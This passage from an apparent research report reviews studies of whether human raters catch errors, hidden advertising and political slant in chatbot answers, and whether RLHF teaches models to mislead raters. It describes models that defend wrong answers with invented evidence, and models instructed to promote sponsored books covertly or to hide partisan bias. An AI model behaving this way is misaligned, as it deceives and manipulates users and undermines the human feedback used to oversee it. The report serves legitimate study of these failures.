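The crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. The researchers' figures rest on only about 60 answers for each tone, so the apparent rise in true errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance, but the gap between the two groups on assertive answers is too large for chance to explain. The researchers also found that 19.3% of assertive answers misrepresented the prompt, compared with 2.6% according to the crowdworkers. Raters can catch that fault by comparing the answer with the prompt, so reluctance to search the web can't be the whole explanation.

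We can use the table to calculate the highest possible hit rate. If every assertive answer that the crowd flagged really contained an error, the crowd caught 2.2 of every 24.6 faulty answers, or 9%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 21% for answers with no instruction about tone and 57% for cautious ones. These figures assume that the researchers' verdicts were correct, although the researchers acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges of their own experiment.

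Individual crowdworkers may have caught more errors than these ceilings suggest. In the first experiment, whose set-up the second largely followed, the researchers combined four people's marks by majority vote, counting a tie as half an error. This method discards many correct marks when most raters miss an error. If each rater independently had a 25% chance of catching an error, the combined verdict would register only about 16% of errors.

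Pay may also have limited how carefully crowdworkers checked. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read a prompt and two answers and consider seven types of error in each answer. Commercial preference annotators may have more or less time, but they also have to choose how much of it to spend on checking.

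A confident tone also raised answers' scores. Perceived assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. The correlation alone doesn't show that tone affected scores, since good answers may deserve to sound confident. But when the hidden instructions deliberately changed the tone, raters scored assertive answers slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers lowest. Cautious instructions also made some models refuse more often or write less useful answers, so tone doesn't fully explain the low scores.

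For biased answers, the loss of detection would do more damage than a small gain in perceived quality. Suppose annotators caught promotion at the three ceiling rates above, the quality gap was 1, and they applied a penalty of 3 whenever they noticed it. By the formula in the previous section, the promotional answer would win 38% of comparisons when written cautiously, 60% with no instruction and 68% when written assertively. Nobody has shown that promotion follows the same pattern as factual errors. A brand name is easier to see than a wrong date, but annotators may assume that a completely confident recommendation of Coinleaf is well founded.

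Complex language didn't have the same effect. Raters' estimates of factual errors hardly differed between simple and complex answers, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones. Raters seem to have responded to confidence in particular, not to everything that makes an answer sound educated.

Hosking and colleagues also suggest that RLHF makes models more assertive. Of the models they tested, Llama 2 was trained most thoroughly on human preferences, and it sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of perceived quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Command 52B scored highly with a less assertive tone, so a model can write well without being as assertive.

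### Does training on human feedback make faults harder to catch?

If annotators reward answers that merely seem right, training could teach a model to produce more of them, which would make the next round of annotation harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this had happened under what they described as standard training.

People judged answers from two language models before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions about long stories. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten computing students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained version, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

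Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. For questions about stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one and from 47% to 70% with the other. For faulty programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The freelancers reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with consistent but untrue arguments, invented evidence, and selective evidence, which can also slant an answer.

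Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training produced this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the experiment's code cut the stories off after a few hundred words during training. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. It therefore couldn't reward the truth, and the language model could gain only by sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the language model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

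They then repaired one of the three training set-ups by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had made no progress. With the shortened stories, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on the choice of model or method of answering as well as on the missing text.

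In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two set-ups. For programming, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In the version they posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such defects explained most of the programming result.

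Wen's team argues in the same post that developers with less computing power than the largest laboratories often have to shorten texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice and presents its training as standard practice. The critics are more persuasive on that point. A reward model without access to the facts may be a fair imitation of a hurried annotator, but readers needed to know about it to judge how far the result applies elsewhere.

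The dispute is about how the models came to give misleading answers, so it does not undermine the measurements of how people responded to them. The freelancers had the story in front of them and money at stake, yet they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before the models were trained, and about two thirds of the more persuasive ones. The study is therefore still good evidence that motivated people with little time can miss faults in a convincing answer, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF would make a model's answers more misleading in this way.

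### The experiments side by side

The newest model in these studies, used by Hahm and colleagues, dates from 2024, and the rest are from 2023 or early 2024. Current models write more fluently and make fewer crude mistakes, so their remaining faults may be harder to catch. But a developer today may employ annotators with more training and time than most of these participants had.

In the table, "matched" means that the researchers tried to keep answers with and without the fault equally good in other respects.

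| Study and models | Fault | Matched? | What raters knew | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues; Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | Needless repetition of "AI" | No, replies with the fault were better | Instructions listed biased content as a fault but didn't mention the word | Only the best reply had the fault in 36.05% of cases, only the worst in 1.31% |
| Wu and Aji; GPT-4 (2023) | Factual errors, bad spelling or bad grammar | Yes, for answers of the same length | Nothing about planted errors | Correct answers scored about 59% against three major errors with the crowd, 83% with experts |
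| Hosking and colleagues, overall scores; MPT, Falcon and Command (2023) | The models' own errors | No | People giving overall scores had no list of errors | Factual errors lowered scores much less than refusals did |
| Hosking and colleagues, tone; the same families and Llama 2 (2023) | The models' own errors, in different tones | Same kinds of prompt, but quality varied with tone | Which types of error to mark, but not that the tone varied | The crowd's combined verdict caught at most 9% of factual errors in assertive answers and 57% in cautious ones |
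| Wen and colleagues; Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder (2023–24) | Wrong answers and faulty programs | No, people judged one answer at a time | That they had to judge correctness | Acceptance of wrong answers about stories rose from 41–47% to 65–70% after training; the cause is in dispute |

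## Do people notice promotion inside a helpful answer?

The faults in the last section were mostly errors, which an annotator can in principle check. Promotion is harder to check because every sentence in a promotional answer may be true. In two experiments, people received chatbot advice containing hidden promotion and were then asked whether they had noticed it. They were shoppers and ordinary chatbot users rather than preference annotators, so the results are better evidence of how visible promotion is than of how annotators would label it.

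### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Most did not know that the software had picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored". Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average no better than the others.

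Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. When a participant described what they wanted, the chatbot could fetch five matching books, one of them sponsored.

There were five conditions. On the search page, sponsored books appeared at the top of the results. In the neutral chat, the sponsored book came first in the row, but every book kept its catalogue description. In the persuasive chat, the model wrote its own descriptions and was told to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never reveal that it was doing so. In the labelled chat, the model had the same goal, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the covert chat, the model was also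 told to be subtle and avoid raising suspicion.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Covert chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

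People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. Persuasion raised the rate at which people picked sponsored books to nearly three times the search page's rate. The five models didn't differ significantly within any condition.

The models rarely made false claims to achieve this. In the persuasive chat, demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Plausible claims of acclaim that nobody could verify from the catalogue were 43 points more common, and superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common. The descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. A rater who only looked for false statements would have found very little of this promotion.

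People were most likely to pick the sponsored book when the model added caveats about the other books or described them with little enthusiasm. Salvi and colleagues didn't control which tactics the models used, so this is a correlation and may partly reflect differences between customers. But it fits the Coinleaf answer, which is biased mostly by omission.

### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of all the books recommended to them and marked the ones the system seemed to favour.

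The detection score is the share of the books a person marked that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. Someone who marks four books, three of them sponsored, scores 75%. Someone who marks one sponsored book and overlooks two others scores 100%, so the score doesn't measure how many of the sponsored books people found. The table shows the average score over everyone in each condition.

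Most of the low scores came from people who noticed no bias. In the persuasive chat, 78% of participants reported no bias and so scored zero. When the other 22% marked books as promoted by the chatbot, they were right 80% of the time.

Even some of those suspicions may have been guesses. About one person in nine reported bias on the search page, where the only promotion was the order of the results. Only 24% of the books they marked were sponsored, hardly more than by chance, so most of these reports look like false alarms. In the covert chat, 14.6% reported bias, which wasn't significantly more than the 10.7% in the neutral chat. But 68% of the books marked in the covert chat were sponsored, so some people there had evidently noticed real bias.

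Hiding the promotion also weakened it. Compared with the neutral chat, open persuasion added 34 percentage points to the share of sponsored choices, while covert persuasion added 14. The detection score was about half as high for covert persuasion as for open persuasion. The covert models described the books more evenly. The difference in length between descriptions of sponsored and other books shrank from 67 words to 29, and perfunctory treatment of the other books almost disappeared. Open persuasion won most customers and left more traces, though nearly four people in five still reported none.

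Salvi and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people struggled to identify adverts on search pages, even though paid results there are separate from the others. In a chatbot conversation, the same model answers the question, selects the products and describes them, so the advertising is mixed in with the advice.

### Did people who noticed resist?

Labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%. However, 55.5% of participants in the labelled chat still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the persuasive chat, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be the experiment's most important result for preference data, because it suggests that people can know about promotion and still choose what is promoted.

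How strongly it suggests this depends on who counts as having noticed. In the labelled chat, 60% of people said they saw no bias, enough to account for every sponsored choice. Suppose noticing did make people resist, so that everyone who reported bias chose a sponsored book only as often as people in the neutral chat did, 26.8% of the time. The rise in reports from 22.3% to 39.9% would then have cut sponsored choices by about 8 points. If those people had refused sponsored books altogether, the cut would have been about 14 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sponsored choices runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the experiment can't rule out either possibility. The labelled chat also took place about two weeks after the persuasive chat, with newly recruited participants.

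However, everyone in the labelled chat had received the warning and had labels on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the labels without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased. If so, many more than 40% knew the book was sponsored, and more than half of the group chose it anyway. That would mean people penalised the promotion only slightly when they knew about it. This reading is plausible but not certain, because the other experiment found that people do overlook such labels.

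The end of the experiment gives a cleaner test, because by then the researchers had told everyone which books were sponsored. Before and after telling them, the researchers let participants keep their book or take a dollar instead. In the persuasive chat, 152 of the 404 participants at first kept the book. After learning about the sponsorship, most of them still kept it, but 26, or about one in six, switched to the dollar. Five other people switched from the dollar to the book. The one-in-six figure probably understates how much people minded being steered, because some of the 152 had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored and had little reason to change their minds, and nobody could exchange their book for a different one.

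After the debriefing, people in the labelled chat changed their minds about as often as those in the persuasive chat, although they had supposedly known about the sponsorship already. They had evidently learned less from the labels than from the debriefing. A "Sponsored" label shows which product is sponsored, but not that the chatbot wrote warmly about this book and coolly about the other four.

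Participants also rated their overall experience from 1 to 5, which is closer to a preference annotator's work than choosing a book. The average was 4.16 in both the neutral and persuasive chats. If a developer had used these ratings as training feedback, the chatbot would have received no penalty for the promotion. However, the persuasive model wrote a description for each book while the neutral one left the catalogue text in place, so the extra help may have offset people's dislike of the promotion. The labelled chat is a fairer comparison because its model behaved almost the same way as the persuasive one. Its average was 4.03, and the difference of 0.13 from the persuasive chat wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

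### Seeing a brand without seeing an advert

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested promotion in everyday tasks that people give a general chatbot. The 179 participants, recruited through Prolific, used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a cover letter, planning a weekend away or drawing up an exercise routine, and then asked it whatever they liked. The researchers told them the study was about the chatbot's personality.

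Some participants used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 without advertising. For the others, the system guessed the user's interests and character from the conversation and picked a product to suit the topic. It instructed the chatbot to mention the product "subtly and smoothly" in a positive light, with a link. About half of those shown advertising also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an ad.

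The chatbot mentioned products about eight times in an average conversation. When Tang and colleagues later asked whether it had mentioned any products or brands, between 67% and 88% of participants in the four advertising groups said yes. Fewer recognised the mentions as advertising, though the researchers give no overall figure. The question about brands may also have reminded people of names they had paid no attention to during the conversation.

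Participants' comments help explain why noticing a brand didn't lead them to suspect an advert. For some, the promotion made the answer look better researched. One had seen Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for references, and one trusted the chatbot because "it seemed to pull information from credible sources".

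Advertising was more obvious when it didn't fit the task. Many participants complained about it in writing tasks, and several told the chatbot to leave products out. One objected to a cover letter in which the applicant suddenly praised the design platform Canva. A preference annotator would probably catch a plug like that, if only because it makes the letter worse. The promotion in the Coinleaf answer doesn't stand out in this way, because the user asked for an app.

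In Tang and colleagues' study, there is no sign that people marked answers down for unlabelled advertising. The participants who received it from GPT-4o rated their chatbot higher for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance than any other group did, including the group that used GPT-4o without advertising. This is only weak evidence that promotion improves an answer, because each group had about 30 people and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Some of the scales were also unreliable. The three statements on neutrality had an internal consistency of 0.42, on a scale where 1 means they measured exactly the same thing. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

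When GPT-4o-mini had instructions to advertise, an AI judge, the larger model GPT-4o, did give its answers lower marks in every category of MT-Bench, an 80-question test of conversational ability. On tests with fixed correct answers, the instructions made little difference. Accuracy on school maths problems, for example, fell from 70.3% to 69.4%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy might not have noticed a change. The AI judge and the human participants assessed different models on different tasks, so we can't conclude that the judge was better at spotting promotion.

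With GPT-4o, participants who had the "Sponsored" link rated the chatbot lower on every scale than those who received advertising without it. Yet across both models, about half of the people with the link said they had never noticed it, and no more than four clicked on it. Those who did notice it may have marked the chatbot down considerably, but the groups were too small to be sure.

Many participants strongly disapproved of advertising in chatbots when they thought about it. Some called it manipulative, and 22 said it had reduced their trust. But most of this criticism came after the survey began asking about products and advertising. Immediately after using the chatbot, people judged it mainly by how helpful it was. Shoppers in the book experiment also reacted less severely than these comments suggest, since most who had kept a book still kept it after the debriefing. People who condemn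 chatbot advertising in a survey may still prefer a promotional answer if nothing prompts them to think of it as advertising.

### When the model promotes itself or its maker

Both experiments tested promotion of books or other companies' brands, so they don't measure how often people would notice a model favouring itself or its maker. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* studies what models recommend, rather than what people notice, under a related conflict of interest in which a sponsored product may cost more than an equally good alternative.

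Tang's results give some reason to expect that people would often miss a chatbot's bias towards its maker's products. If participants thought that a chatbot mentioned LinkedIn because it was popular, they might accept a recommendation of the maker's own well-known software for the same reason. Readers should find the bias easier to suspect when they know who built the model, because the company's interest is then plain. Preference annotators may not know this, since a developer can show them two answers without naming the models. Those who do know could find it difficult to mark down an answer for favouring the company that pays them.

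### How preference annotators differ from these participants

Preference annotators see two answers side by side, which could make promotion easier to notice. If one answer recommends only Coinleaf and the other mentions four apps, the contrast may prompt an annotator to ask why. That helps only when the other answer is more balanced, and people can miss bias even when they can compare. In the persuasive chat, participants saw five descriptions together, one much longer and warmer than the rest, and 78% still reported no bias.

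Annotators also differ from shoppers because they have to decide which answer is better, and unfair treatment of the alternatives counts against an answer even if Coinleaf is a decent app. A shopper who knows that a novel is sponsored can sensibly choose it because she wants to read it, and in the book experiment she lost nothing by doing so, because the sponsored books were as good as the others. The 55.5% who chose a sponsored book in the labelled chat is therefore a figure that probably understates how much annotators would penalise promotion if they noticed it and had instructions to mark it down.

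The shoppers expected to receive the book, so they had a personal reason to think about the recommendations. An annotator won't use the budgeting app and may have dozens more pairs to judge. But she is paid to compare answers closely and can reread them before deciding, whereas the shoppers answered the question about bias from memory. That question also prompted them to think about bias, though, so their detection rates could overstate how often annotators notice it when they only have to pick the better answer.

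The formula from earlier in the report gives the promotional answer's win rate if annotators noticed promotion as often as the shoppers correctly identified it. This example assumes that the promotional answer has a quality advantage of 1 over its neutral rival, and that an annotator who notices the promotion applies a severe penalty of 3. The promotional answer would then win 62% of comparisons at the persuasive chat's detection score, 67% at the covert chat's, and 52% even at the labelled chat's. A developer could give annotators a similar warning as a brief form of training, but could add the labels only if it already knew which answers were promotional.

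## Do people notice political slant and propaganda?

An annotator who doubts the Coinleaf answer can see which app it favours, but a slanted answer about rent caps may contain only ordinary arguments and true figures, with no brand name to make her suspicious. In two experiments, people used a politically one-sided model without being told it was one-sided, and the researchers then asked them how balanced it was. The participants were writers and chatbot users rather than preference annotators, and the models date from 2022 and 2023. Other researchers have told people to look for bias and mark the biased words, which shows how much careful readers find when that is their only task.

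### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. Replies had to be at least five sentences long. About a third of the participants wrote without help. The rest had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

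One group used an assistant set to argue that social media is good for society, and another used one set to argue that it is bad. The researchers placed one hidden instruction before the participant's text and another just before the latest sentence. With only the first instruction, the model tended to argue the participant's side when the participant argued strongly against its assigned view.

Another 500 people labelled the sentences in the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When two people labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

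Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since those who wrote fastest were the most affected. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also moved towards the assistant's view. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers didn't test whether they lasted. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

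### Why raters saw an opinion that writers missed

Participants also rated how much they agreed that the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed with this description, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion. More than half of the opposing group still called the suggestions balanced.

The opinion was plain enough in the text. To check that the hidden instructions had worked, Jakesch and colleagues gave a sample of the suggestions to the people labelling sentences. These raters marked 86% of the full sentences as supporting the intended side and 8% as balanced. If the sentences were independent, someone who read five of them would have about an 85% chance of seeing at least four that supported the intended side.

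This suggests that people are much more likely to notice a slant if they are asked about it as they read. The raters had to decide which side each sentence took, while the writers were trying to produce a post and could use or ignore a suggestion without thinking about its politics. Preference annotators are in a similar position to the writers if they are asked only which answer is better.

However, we can't treat the difference between 86% and 10% or 30% as the effect of being asked. The first figure is a share of sentences and the other two are shares of people. The raters also had an easier question, because they could label every sentence correctly without considering whether the whole set was balanced. For example, "Social media helps people keep in touch" clearly takes a side but is not unfair. A slant appears only when nearly all the other sentences take the same side.

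The writers judged the suggestions from memory and may not have read all of them. The suggestions they saw were also more mixed than the 86% implies, because when the assistant completed a sentence the writer had begun, raters marked only 62% of the results as supporting the intended side. The survey statement combined two qualities, so writers who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided might still have agreed with it. Writers who wanted to criticise social media may also have seen no fault in an assistant that helped them do so.

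The experiment also had no group with a balanced assistant, so we don't know how many people would have called balanced suggestions unbalanced. Some of the 10% may have been false alarms.

### Partisan chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A hidden instruction told the model to respond as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or, for comparison, a neutral citizen. The partisan instructions also prohibited words that would reveal the bias, such as "liberal" or "Republican". The researchers worded these instructions partly to keep the bias from being too obvious.

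In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics before and after learning about them from the chatbot. One topic was usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which requires counselling beforehand and makes divorce harder. The other was usually popular with liberals, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants. Participants could ask whatever they liked but had to send at least three messages.

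On the conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive of the proposals than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less supportive. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect there, perhaps because the neutral chatbot had also increased support, leaving little room for a further increase.

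In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The table shows the average change for people whose chatbot had the opposite politics to their own.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
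| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

All these changes were in the direction the chatbot favoured, although the last is small enough to be due to chance. Participants in this task often treated the chatbot as an adviser, and 48% asked for its opinion.

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the models had been "biased in any way". Of those who had used a partisan chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The paper doesn't report the share for the neutral chatbot, but its other figures imply 17 out of 111, or 15%. So people could tell the partisan chatbots from the neutral one to some extent, but far from reliably. At these rates, if only one chatbot in 20 were partisan, about one in six suspicions of bias would be correct.

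The 54% hit rate is well above the 10% and 30% in the writing experiment. The chatbots may have been more obviously one-sided, since they argued with users over several messages and on more than one subject. The question also mentioned bias and didn't ask which side the chatbot had favoured, so someone who suspected a different bias would have counted as correct.

If preference annotators noticed slant 54% of the time and applied a penalty of 3 whenever they did, the formula given earlier implies that a slanted answer with a quality advantage of 1 would win 40% of comparisons. With an advantage of 2, it would win 55%.

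### Did recognising the bias protect people?

Fisher and colleagues found that recognising the bias had no significant effect in either task, and concluded that people who recognised it were influenced about as much as those who didn't. They acknowledge that the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, so those who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as having a chatbot that argued more forcefully.

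Their analysis also seems unsuited to the question. For the political topics, they scored each change of opinion on a scale from liberal to conservative, then added a single regression term for whether the person had correctly judged if the chatbot was biased. That term shows whether people who judged correctly moved further left or right than the others. But people who resist a conservative chatbot end up further left than they otherwise would, and people who resist a liberal one end up further right. In a single term, these effects tend to cancel out, even if noticing the bias protected everyone. To measure protection, the researchers would have needed a separate term for each chatbot.

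The budget analysis has the same problem, and so does the paper's more hopeful finding that people who said they knew more about AI were less affected. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that one-sided chatbots shift opinions and that nearly half of users don't report any bias, but little evidence about whether those who noticed the bias discounted the advice. The book experiment in the previous section is more informative on that question because its researchers told people about the sponsorship and then let them reconsider.

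### How well people mark bias when that is the task

People in both experiments had tasks other than looking for slant. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) set a task that consisted only of looking for it. They collected sentences from Wikipedia articles whose neutrality was in dispute and kept those where an editor had changed a single word to remove bias, for example from "McMansions" to "homes". The task was to read the original sentence and find the word the editor had changed.

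A program trained on such edits found the word in 34% of the test sentences, and in 59% when it had three guesses. People who tried the same task did only slightly better. Unlike preference annotators, they already knew that every sentence was biased.

A reader who couldn't identify the biased word may still have sensed that the sentence was unfair. The answer key also came from individual editors' decisions, so a reader who picked another loaded word in the same sentence would have been marked wrong. But the material is a useful comparison for chatbot answers, because Wikipedia's editors try to sound neutral and the bias that remains tends to be subtle.

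Newspaper propaganda should be easier to spot. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) hired professional annotators to read 451 articles and mark every passage that used any of 18 propaganda techniques, including name-calling, appeals to fear, slogans and straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's argument). The annotators had definitions, examples and a flowchart beside the text. About 82% of the articles came from outlets that a media-rating site had classed as propagandistic, so there was plenty of propaganda to find.

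Two annotators read each article separately, then met a third person to agree on a final version. Before the meeting, agreement on which passages contained propaganda was only 0.30 for one pair of annotators and 0.34 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The measure is strict, but Da San Martino and colleagues still considered these values low. When a match also required naming the same technique, agreement fell only a little, to 0.24 and 0.28. Most disagreements therefore came from one annotator missing a passage, rather than from the two naming different techniques.

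The records of these meetings give a rough idea of the hit rate. In the first stage, 11,122 passages were marked by only one of the two annotators, and 5,921 of them were kept after discussion. The final corpus has 7,485 passages. If each kept passage counts once in that total, about four fifths of the final passages had been missed by one of the two annotators. The average hit rate would then be about 60%, which is probably too high because it leaves out any passage that both annotators missed. False alarms were common too, since 47% of the passages marked by only one annotator were dropped.

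The work took 395 hours of labour, or more than 50 minutes per article. By comparison, crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues typically took less than three minutes to check a pair of answers for errors.

Newer projects have also found it hard to get people to mark the same passages. In *ProBel* (2026), which covers 23 techniques, agreement between individual annotators and the final labels was 0.535 for English and 0.546 for Arabic. This comparison is more lenient than one between two people working separately, because the final labels draw on the individual ones. In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), annotators trained in several rounds before marking Indian news articles. Their average overlap score was 0.63, where 1 means identical markings, but this was measured on only 20 articles, chosen to include ambiguous cases.

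People agree much better when they judge a text as a whole. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a study of propaganda by language models, two annotators judged whether each of 200 articles was propaganda. Their agreement was 0.85, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) reports a similar but weaker pattern for tweets, with three annotators agreeing moderately on broad categories and less well on specific techniques.

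The verdict on a whole text is more relevant to preference data, because an annotator can reject a propagandistic answer without finding every loaded phrase in it. But how often annotators agree on that verdict depends on the material. Two people will easily agree if most articles are either blatant propaganda or plainly innocent, but a mildly slanted answer to a question about rent may be much harder to judge. Two people can also agree because both missed the same slant.

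### Loaded wording and omission

Da San Martino and colleagues included only propaganda techniques that annotators could judge from the article itself. They left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that support one side, because annotators would have had to consult other sources. The agreement figures for their corpus therefore cover only propaganda that can be identified from the text alone.

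An annotator doesn't need to know housing policy to object to an answer that calls every opponent of a rent cap a friend of slumlords. An answer with five developed arguments for a cap and one weak argument against it is harder to judge. She can count the arguments, but the count doesn't show whether the imbalance is unwarranted, because on some questions the evidence favours one side. If the answer never mentions how a cap might affect the building of new homes, only someone who already knows that argument will notice that it's missing.

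Annotators also need outside knowledge to judge some loaded words. In the sample of 100 Wikipedia edits that Recasens and colleagues analysed, 57% concerned openly subjective or one-sided terms such as "McMansions". The other 43% concerned words that affect how certain a claim seems. One editor changed "revealed" to "indicated" in a sentence about research on an effect of meditation. "Revealed" treats the effect as established, which is fair if experts generally accept it and biased if only its supporters do. An annotator has to know the state of the research to tell which is the case.

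The partisan chatbots seem to have relied mostly on selective emphasis. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations for persuasion techniques, using a list that overlaps heavily with the one for news propaganda, and found no significant difference between the partisan and neutral chatbots. All three often appealed to values and authority, repeated themselves and oversimplified the consequences of a choice. They clearly differed in which aspects of the budget they stressed, with the conservative chatbot talking more about security and the liberal one more about fairness and equality.

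So an annotator with a checklist of propaganda techniques might have found about as many in the neutral chatbot's advice as in the partisan advice. But the difference in techniques only narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also checked only 5% of GPT-4's labels, and they checked whether the techniques it had listed were plausible, not whether it had missed others. They had also told the partisan models to hide their politics, which may have discouraged cruder methods.

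As with promotion, a preference annotator may notice that an answer leaves out an argument by comparing it with the other answer. But developers often take both answers from the same model or closely related ones, so both may leave out the same argument.

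## Do annotators' own views decide what they call biased?

Whether an answer seems fair depends partly on who is reading it. If it gives five arguments for a rent cap and one against, a tenants' campaigner may think the balance is about right, while a landlord may call it propaganda. Without an agreed list of biased answers, we can't calculate a hit rate, the share of biased answers that annotators catch. We also can't tell whether an annotator who flags a true statement has raised a false alarm, or whether one who accepts a slanted statement as plain fact has missed anything.

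*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) draws on earlier research to distinguish two reasons labellers disagree. They may hold different opinions on the subject, or the text or the instructions may be ambiguous. Clearer instructions can remove the ambiguity but not the difference of opinion.

A labeller who disagrees with most others may be right. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that if a developer treats the average label as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased. That labeller isn't necessarily prejudiced, and she may know more than the others if the text is about her own community. The paper cites research on practitioners who couldn't tell minority opinions from failures to follow the instructions.

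### Statements people agree with seem neutral

*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, describes a test of whether people's opinions affect what they call biased. The researchers chose ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, and took four opinionated statements on each from Wikipedia or ideological books. For each topic, two statements supported a central claim, such as "Abortion should be legal", and two opposed it. Crowd workers would read an explanation of biased and neutral wording, with examples, and label each statement "biased", "neutral" or "I don't know". They would say how far they agreed with the central claims only after labelling the statements.

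In 2019, the same team found that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, and that experienced workers did so too. Gemalmaz and Yin (2021) found in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* that workers were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it.

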